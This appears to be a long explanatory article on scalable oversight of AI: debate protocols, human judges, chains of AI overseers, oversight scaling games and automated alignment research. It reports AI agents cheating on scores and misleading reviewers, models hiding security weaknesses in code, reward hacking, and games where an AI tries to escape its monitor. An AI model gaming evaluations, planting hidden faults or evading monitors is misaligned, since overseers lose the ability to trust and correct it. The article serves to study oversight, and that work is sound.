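
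In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's original answer. Half of them also saw arguments for both options. The arguments made no significant difference overall, although they seemed to help when the model was wrong.

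In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 40 of them the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

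The second experiment gave overseers many more resources. Its 106 freelancers were each paid at least $840 and asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first. Half also received a list of GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. If they all took the recommended 20 minutes, they spent about 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. One reason the suggestions didn't help may be that experts judged only about 40% of them likely to be useful.

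Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who finds that three of GPT-4's claims are true may trust its conclusion more, even though the fourth is wrong. Material online may also have misled GPT-4 and the participants in the same way.

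Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their results varied widely. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But seeing the AI's answer first might hold back strong participants as well as help weak ones.

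Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than human judges who simply heard a modern frontier model argue for its preferred answer. In the version of the paper published in 2026, they add that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

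The difference from the fact-checking study fits the formula. In that study, people saw only cases on which they were better than the AI, and the most helpful assistant hid its verdict. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people saw every case, were barely better than chance without help, and knew the model's answer before they began their research. Nobody had identified a set of cases on which people's judgement was better than the model's.

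### When the AI is better on every set of cases

As AI improves, people are likely to be better on fewer cases. At some point, the AI may be more accurate on every group of cases that anyone can identify, including those where its confidence is low and those where the physician's is highest. If only accuracy matters and each case gets only one judge, the hospital should then let the AI judge every case.

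The physician would still be right in some cases where the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, where the AI picks the right drug 95% of the time and the physician 80% of the time, exactly one of them is right in 23 cases out of 100. The AI is wrong in 4 of those 23 (about 17%), compared with about 1% of the other 77.

Her disagreement is therefore a useful signal that a case deserves a better check, such as a laboratory test or a specialist with more time. The hospital could run that check on 23 patients instead of 100 and still have a chance of finding most of the AI's errors. She doesn't have to be a better judge than the AI for this to work, but it fails if she tends to make the same mistakes, or if she sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it. The check must also be more reliable than the AI in the disputed cases, and such a check may not exist.

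Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better on average. An AI rater may have unexpected weaknesses in some areas, and a system trained to satisfy it may learn to exploit them. A human rater with different weaknesses would make such exploitation harder. An AI rater might also deliberately sabotage the process. These arguments don't depend on the human being more accurate in ordinary cases, and neither does the case for keeping a veto as a power to stop.

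Their most distinctive argument is that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI in cases defined by human preferences. If a patient would rather have two good years than four years of severe side effects, a plan that ignores this preference is wrong for him, no matter how much medical knowledge went into it.

This is partly right, but it doesn't follow that people judge their own values accurately. They contradict themselves, change their answers when someone rephrases the question, and often don't foresee how they will feel about a result. An AI might predict what a patient would choose after careful reflection better than the patient can while tired and frightened. If its predictions were good enough, asking the patient might seem unnecessary.

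Even then, someone would have to test the predictions, and the only way to do that is to compare them with what people say when they have the time and information to think it over. People's values also change, so the hospital would have to repeat the comparison. It would therefore still need people to provide the standard for judging the AI, though possibly only for a sample of cases.

This role is much narrower than the one the physician began with. Her values give her no advantage in predicting whether two drugs will interact, because that is a question of fact. The patient has the authority to decide which side effects are worth bearing, and the AI may predict his decision better than she does. The argument from values is a good reason for the hospital to ask the patient, but not for it to give the physician's signature extra weight.

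## Can arguments between AIs lead a weaker judge to the right answer?

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for hours did no better than if they had accepted every one. No one in that experiment was assigned to argue against GPT-4. In debate, a second AI tries to convince the judge that the first is wrong.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so during training both learn to make whatever arguments win. If true arguments win more often than false ones, the AIs learn to tell the truth. People who use the trained system can skip the debate and ask for an answer.

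### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose a patient has had 64 doses of a drug that becomes dangerous above a certain lifetime total. One AI, Alice, says the total so far is 6,400 mg, which is safe. The other, Bob, says it is 6,500 mg, which is over the limit. The judge is a physician who has no time to add up the 64 doses.

1. Alice splits her total and says that the first 32 doses and the last 32 came to 3,200 mg each.
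2. Bob accepts the first figure but says the last 32 doses came to 3,300 mg.
3. Alice splits those 32 doses in the same way, and Bob again points to the half he disputes.
4. After six splits, they disagree about a single dose. Alice says it was 100 mg and Bob says it was 200 mg.
5. The physician looks up that dose in the patient's record and declares a winner.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her halves must be wrong, so Bob can always point to an error. The physician only has to check that the halves add up to the total at each split, then read one entry in the record. A million doses would take 20 splits. But the method works only if neither AI can falsify the record.

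The AIs can also narrow disputes that don't involve arithmetic, which is most of them, to a question the judge can check. Suppose Alice recommends a drug, Bob objects that it interacts with the patient's heart medicine, and Alice replies that the patient stopped taking that medicine in March. The physician can check the medication list without knowing every argument for and against the drug. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner who can't tell whether a professional's move is good can still watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

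### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical result in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program's running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. By itself, it can correctly answer questions in the class P. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP. If two AIs debate in front of it and both play optimally, it can answer any question in PSPACE.

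PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a game of Go of limited length if neither player made a mistake. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

The proof relies on debate having the same structure as these problems. Alice wins if she can make an opening statement, answer whatever Bob replies, answer whatever he replies to that, and so on, so that the judge ends up agreeing with her. Every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form.

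Optimal play means each AI always makes the best possible statement, however long it takes to find. The judge must also apply its rule without mistakes. No real debate meets these conditions, and the 2018 paper presents the result only as an analogy. Its case for debate in practice depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it says experiments have to settle.

In the paper's own very simple experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs arguing for different digits chose which pixels to reveal. The AIs could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like.

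### A flaw that neither side can find

In the example of the 64 doses, Bob knew which half was wrong. Debate can fail when he knows that Alice's argument has a flaw but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers, following earlier work by Barnes.

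Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he challenges one of the other nine, Alice only has to defend a true claim. If she keeps dividing the range he picks into ten, his chance of picking the range that contains the factor five times in a row is 1 in 100,000.

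The judge could run the quick test herself here, but many questions have no such test. She also can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about a sound argument too.

The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only by assuming optimal play, since an optimal Bob could find the factors. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

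### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to require Alice to state her whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest AI can win with a moderate amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original halving method doesn't.

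The drawback is that the AI has to write out a complete argument, in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. Alice could no longer claim that a range contains no factors without showing the work for every number in it, which would be impossible when the number being factored is this large. For a piece of software, the AI would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate then loses much of its appeal, which was that the AIs could address only the point in dispute.

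### Betting on where the flaw is

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, also narrows the dispute to smaller claims but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with the claim she chose until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

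In the prime number example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a true claim, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim into ten, he can give each part a 99% chance, and his error shrinks to 1 point. Alice can therefore hide the flaw from Bob, but she gains almost nothing by doing so.

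The guarantee that an honest Alice can win needs two further assumptions. She must be able to answer correctly every smaller claim that her argument produces. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability

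*ρ × ε*

of being wrong, where *ρ* is a number that measures how fragile the argument is.

The paper gives the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4 regardless of the number of studies. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100. Prover-estimator debate therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence better than long deductions, and a physician's diagnosis might be of either kind.

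The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and Bob can still beat an unstable argument that is false. But a hospital that used the protocol might lose some of the AI's best plans, because an argument that goes beyond what physicians know may well depend on a few delicate steps.

The guarantees are also weaker in practice than they sound. Alice's guaranteed average reward for honesty is only 1/*ρ* raised to the number of rounds plus one. With a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256, which might be hard to detect during training among other influences on the reward. The bound on Bob's computation grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims per round. It includes a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the paper assumes that the number of claims stays small.

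An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, then became co-authors on the July 2026 version. The correction makes the result more credible, but it also shows that experts in the field can miss an error in a proof.

### Questioning a single AI

A judge who can choose her own checks may not need a second AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that use one AI instead of two for the same kind of problem as doubly-efficient debate. Both approaches define correctness by human judgements, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who makes mistakes.

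The main example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once. She then picks requirements at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed.

How many passes are enough depends on two numbers. One is the chance that a correctly performed check would expose a false claim, *d*. The other is the chance that the person performs the check correctly, *c*. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

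*1 − c × d*

To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the person needs enough checks that the probabilities of a false claim passing each one multiply to 5% or less. But each added check also gives a sound claim another chance to fail, because the AI might cite the wrong record or the person might misread it.

The table applies this to treatment plans, assuming that an honest AI answers each question adequately 99% of the time. The last column is a guaranteed minimum, so the real figure could be higher.

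| Requirements a faulty plan breaks | Checks performed correctly | Passes needed | Sound plans accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | 99% | 11 | 80% |
| At least 25% | 90% | 12 | 25% |
| At least 5% | 99% | 60 | 30% |
| At least 5% | 90% | 66 | 0.05% |

If a plan has 20 requirements and a faulty plan might break only one of them, the physician needs 60 random checks. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker. Random checks save time only if a faulty plan is likely to break many requirements, or if the task has a test that exposes any error with high probability.

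These guarantees hold however cleverly the AI argues, because only passed checks count as evidence. But someone must be able to break the claim into checks and justify both probabilities. If the physician can't perform a check reliably at all, *c* is zero and passing it provides no evidence. It is also hard to see what list of requirements would establish that one cancer therapy is better than another.

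Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the protocol with people. In simulations, a second AI checked the answers, and those it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Experiments before 2026

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had human experts play the AIs, and found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues got similar results with AI debaters in 2024, and also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question directly.

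The judge's lack of information may therefore explain much of debate's early success. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a hidden text helps even a judge who is poor at weighing arguments. Such quotes help less with overseeing an AI above expert level, because a physician may have the whole patient record and still not understand it.

### AI judges and a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer.

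The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they handle correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
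| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the false alarm rate. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same benefit, so that improvement doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone.

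Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate produced no gain. For example, among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those under consultancy but only 16–31% of those with a critic, whose opinion it treated as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

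Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. The benefit resembles the help CriticGPT gave human code reviewers more than the long exchanges in the theory.

The successful judges also scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so a hospital with an honest and competent critic would do about as well using the critic's verdict alone. The judge would become valuable if the critic had learned to mislead, but the experiment didn't test this. The critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions, and they seldom invented faults in right ones.

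### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

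| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The experiment provides good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but much weaker evidence that it makes people reliable judges. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, and the percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92. With so few people, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment doesn't establish that participants did better than chance. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

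Some other results are more encouraging. Among human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, accuracy was 74%, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. A hospital could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need another check. Voting also helped, but further discussion among the judges did not.

The title's claim about weaker AI models is too broad, because GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant. Both models were far more accurate than people before and after the debates, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. A model that already knows the answer gains little from debate and can still be persuaded to abandon that answer.

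The researchers also gave AI judges a false belief through their instructions. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but not Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers say the result for identical judges could challenge the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. It may also mean that the models kept the beliefs they had been told to hold.

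Debate was originally meant for training AIs, and none of the work above tests that use. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, write that Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI judge's ratings. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

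### Is the truth easier to defend?

If an AI can persuade people of anything, an honest opponent may not be enough to protect the judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

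The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AIs moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters who returned were still 4.1 points behind after two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, the AI was about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

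The AIs' advantage seems to come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the AIs to the length and speed of human messages, the AIs made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

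This is a problem for consultancy, where one AI also talks and nobody contradicts it. It also suggests that a judge's own sense of whether she is hearing the truth offers little protection. The AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, but a judge usually gives her verdict straight after hearing the arguments.

The study doesn't show that lies beat the truth in a debate, because there was no opponent to refute them. The policy questions also had no agreed right answer, so nobody could count how often the AIs led people to a wrong one. In a debate between two copies of the same AI, both sides are equally good at persuasion, so the result depends on how much the truth helps the honest side. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that the truth can help, at least when the debaters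 can quote a text that the judge can't see.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the rules of a debate matter. If one AI makes 37 claims and the other has time to answer ten, the remaining 27 may persuade the judge just because nobody challenged them. Strict limits on length, or a rule that each AI must stick to one line of argument, would make it harder to win this way.

The results are more worrying for a debate between an AI and a human expert. Suppose a physician rejects the AI's plan and both argue their case in writing to a hospital committee. The AI can produce several times as many claims as she can, and the committee may find it more convincing even when she is right. Giving both sides the same word limit and time to reply would remove much of that advantage, and the physician could use her own AI to help her prepare. She would still be at a disadvantage if she knew the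 plan was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

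## How far can a chain of AI overseers reach above human level?

A physician who can't judge an AI's plan might get help from another AI she already trusts. Nested oversight extends this into a chain in which each system, once checked, oversees a stronger one. The hospital's physicians might start with a model whose plans they can judge. If it passes, it helps them check a slightly better model, which helps them check the next. After enough rounds, the hospital would be using an AI far above any physician's level, although no overseer had to check a system much stronger than itself.

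A chain of AI overseers works only if every check in it works. If each check works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten checks works only about 60% of the time.

### Three ways to build a chain

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines their answers. For a treatment plan, one copy might check the doses and another the drug interactions. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of that model to answer harder questions. The method only works on questions that can be split up, and any mistake in a combined answer becomes training data for the next model.

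Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, builds the chain from evaluations. A reward model learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate an output, and developers use its predictions to train another AI. When outputs are too complicated for people to rate alone, AI assistants trained using ratings of easier work help people rate them. CriticGPT, which pointed out bugs to human code reviewers, could be one link in such a chain.

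Weak-to-strong generalization relies on the stronger model to make up for its overseer's mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform the weak ones. One explanation is that the strong model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only need to specify the task. A physician's imperfect verdicts might then be enough to train an AI that judges plans better than she does.

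Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

*(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

Later work has produced much higher scores, but only on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and recovered 97% in five days, using about $18,000 of computing.

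The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. Another method worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's knowledge well enough, and that the method itself may be sound.

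The agents could submit answers for scoring any number of times, and some found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. The scoring also relied on correct labels, which a hospital does not have for plans that no physician can judge. The hospital would have to choose a method by its results on easier cases and hope that it still worked on the harder ones.

### Oversight as a contest

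Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to calculate how far a chain could reach. They treat each act of oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, the kind chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))*

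Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and the model links them to general capability. Below some minimum capability, a player is so bad at the game that small gains in capability don't improve its skill. Above that minimum, skill rises in a straight line until the player has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. The slope is the number of points of skill a player gains for each point of general capability. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fit this pattern.

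In a chain, the first overseer plays a game against a slightly more capable system. If the overseer wins, that system becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins its game, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of winning each game.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and the hospital wants to use a system whose general capability is 800 points above its first overseer's. The system is 400 points ahead at the oversight game. If it were only as capable as the overseer, its skill at the game would be 800 points lower, which would put it 400 points behind. A chain is useful because the game favours the overseer when the players are equally capable. With *n* equal steps, the overseen system's lead at each step is 800/*n* − 400.

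| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Overseer wins each step | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | −200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | −240 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | −320 | 86.3% | 23.0% |

Smaller steps make each game easier but require more games. This overseer would lose one game in 11 even against an equally capable opponent, so beyond four steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier games.

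The best chain still fails two times out of three. To succeed 96% of the time over the same distance, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,000 points over an equally capable opponent, which means beating it 99.7% of the time. A chain only helps an overseer that already has an advantage. With no lead, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps do slightly worse.

The chance of success also falls as the final system gets further above the first overseer. If the hospital wanted to reach 1,600 points above its first overseer in the same game, eight steps of 200 points would succeed only 11% of the time. This is consistent with the finding by Engels and colleagues that a larger gap in general capability makes oversight easier, because they hold the final system's lead in the game fixed. If a system needs more general capability to achieve the same lead, the game must favour the overseer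 more strongly.

### What four games suggest

The researchers estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify by discussion which player is secretly eliminating them. In debate, the judge is also a language model. In backdoor code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

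The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The trend is more encouraging, because judges improved with general capability while debaters did not get better at winning. Capability also helped overseers more than their opponents in Mafia and wargames.

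In backdoor code, greater capability helped the attackers more. More capable models won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked as intended. The inspector was no worse at spotting a working fault from a strong model than from a weak one. If that pattern continued, the attackers' progress should slow once nearly all their faults worked, and the straight-line projection would overstate the danger. If future models also learned to hide faults better, the projection would understate it.

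These percentages illustrate the method more than they forecast results. The attackers were ordinary models told to misbehave, not systems that had learned to do so in training. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. Multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that the steps are independent, but the outcome of one could make success at the next more or less likely. General capability was measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, which reflect how people rate chatbots' answers. The tested models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so even the estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the tested range.

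A hospital that kept upgrading its AI would also face the risk more than once. If every generation needed a new chain and each chain had a 10% chance of failing, at least one failure would be more likely than not by the seventh generation.

### A broken link that looks sound

Each game ends with a verdict on who won, but in a real chain a failed check can look exactly like a successful one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this risk for a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation safe. The agents might sabotage the work, or they might report that they couldn't find a solution. The paper concentrates on a third case, in which honest agents produce convincing research that contains a serious error, and people wrongly believe that the next system is safe.

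Suppose a trusted model designs the tests for the hospital's next AI and leaves out patients with failing kidneys. The new AI passes, becomes the trusted model and uses the same tests on its successor. Each generation passes, which makes the hospital more confident, but even a stronger overseer won't find the gap unless it checks the tests themselves.

The paper argues that such errors are likely because important parts of the research are "fuzzy tasks", many of which are hard to supervise. The risk should be smaller where good tests already exist, and the best evidence that AI can do this kind of work comes from such cases.

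### AI systems that train other AI systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. In the main experiments, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

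For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems these ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting an agent with a human idea didn't improve its results. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their scores and the people couldn't, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

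The most relevant result for nested oversight comes from a smaller experiment in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full training.

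This resembles one link in a chain, but the two models were almost equally capable, and the stronger one had already received some safety training. The 65% figure may be too generous because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same audit that produced it. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to alignment in general. The evidence covers only failures that someone already knows how to measure, although Anthropic's post about the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

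The agents needed oversight too, and much of it came from other AI systems. One monitor read each method's code before it ran and rejected methods that broke the rules. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a third monitor searched the agents' records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and some had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported.

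The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and some of their monitors, so those monitors may make the same mistakes as the agents. The researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent pursuing high scores more strongly might manipulate the evaluation itself.

### A limit on the average failure rate

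In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a limit on how often oversight fails, whereas none of these experiments guarantees that it will work. In their method, several weak overseers restrain a stronger AI, and a program adjusts how much weight the overseers' concerns receive.

Suppose the hospital's AI proposes several plans for a patient and rates each one. The options always include a baseline, a cautious default such as the standard treatment.

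1. Each overseer gives every plan a score.
2. For each plan, the program adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the baseline. The total is the plan's penalty.
3. The program multiplies the penalty by a weight, *λ*, subtracts the result from the AI's own rating and selects the plan with the highest total.
4. Someone reports how much harm the selected plan caused, from 0 to 1. Harm above a target *α* raises *λ*, and harm below it lowers *λ*.

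After *T* decisions, the average harm is at most

*α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / T*

where *λ_start* is the initial weight, *λ_safe* is a weight high enough that the program always selects the baseline, and *η* controls the size of the adjustments. If the target is 5%, *λ_safe* is 3, *λ_start* is 0 and *η* is 0.3, the average harm can't exceed 16% after 100 decisions or 6% after 1,100.

The theorem holds whichever cases arise, even if an opponent chooses them. It assumes that the baseline never causes harm, that every other option receives some penalty, and that the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite. The initial weight also can't be far above *λ_safe*. Someone must observe the exact harm after every decision, although weaker limits hold when reports are delayed or noisy.

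This works even if the overseers' scores are meaningless, because harmful plans would still push *λ* up until the program fell back on the baseline. The guarantee depends on a harmless baseline and accurate reports of harm. Good overseers let the hospital use more of the AI's better plans.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time the researchers told it to hide a security weakness in the most thorough one. Ten instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed the solutions. The baseline was the least thorough solution, which never contained a planted weakness.

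| Method | Solutions used with a planted weakness | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with a target of 5%, the hospital's software team would get only about a seventh of the extra solutions that the thorough agent could provide.

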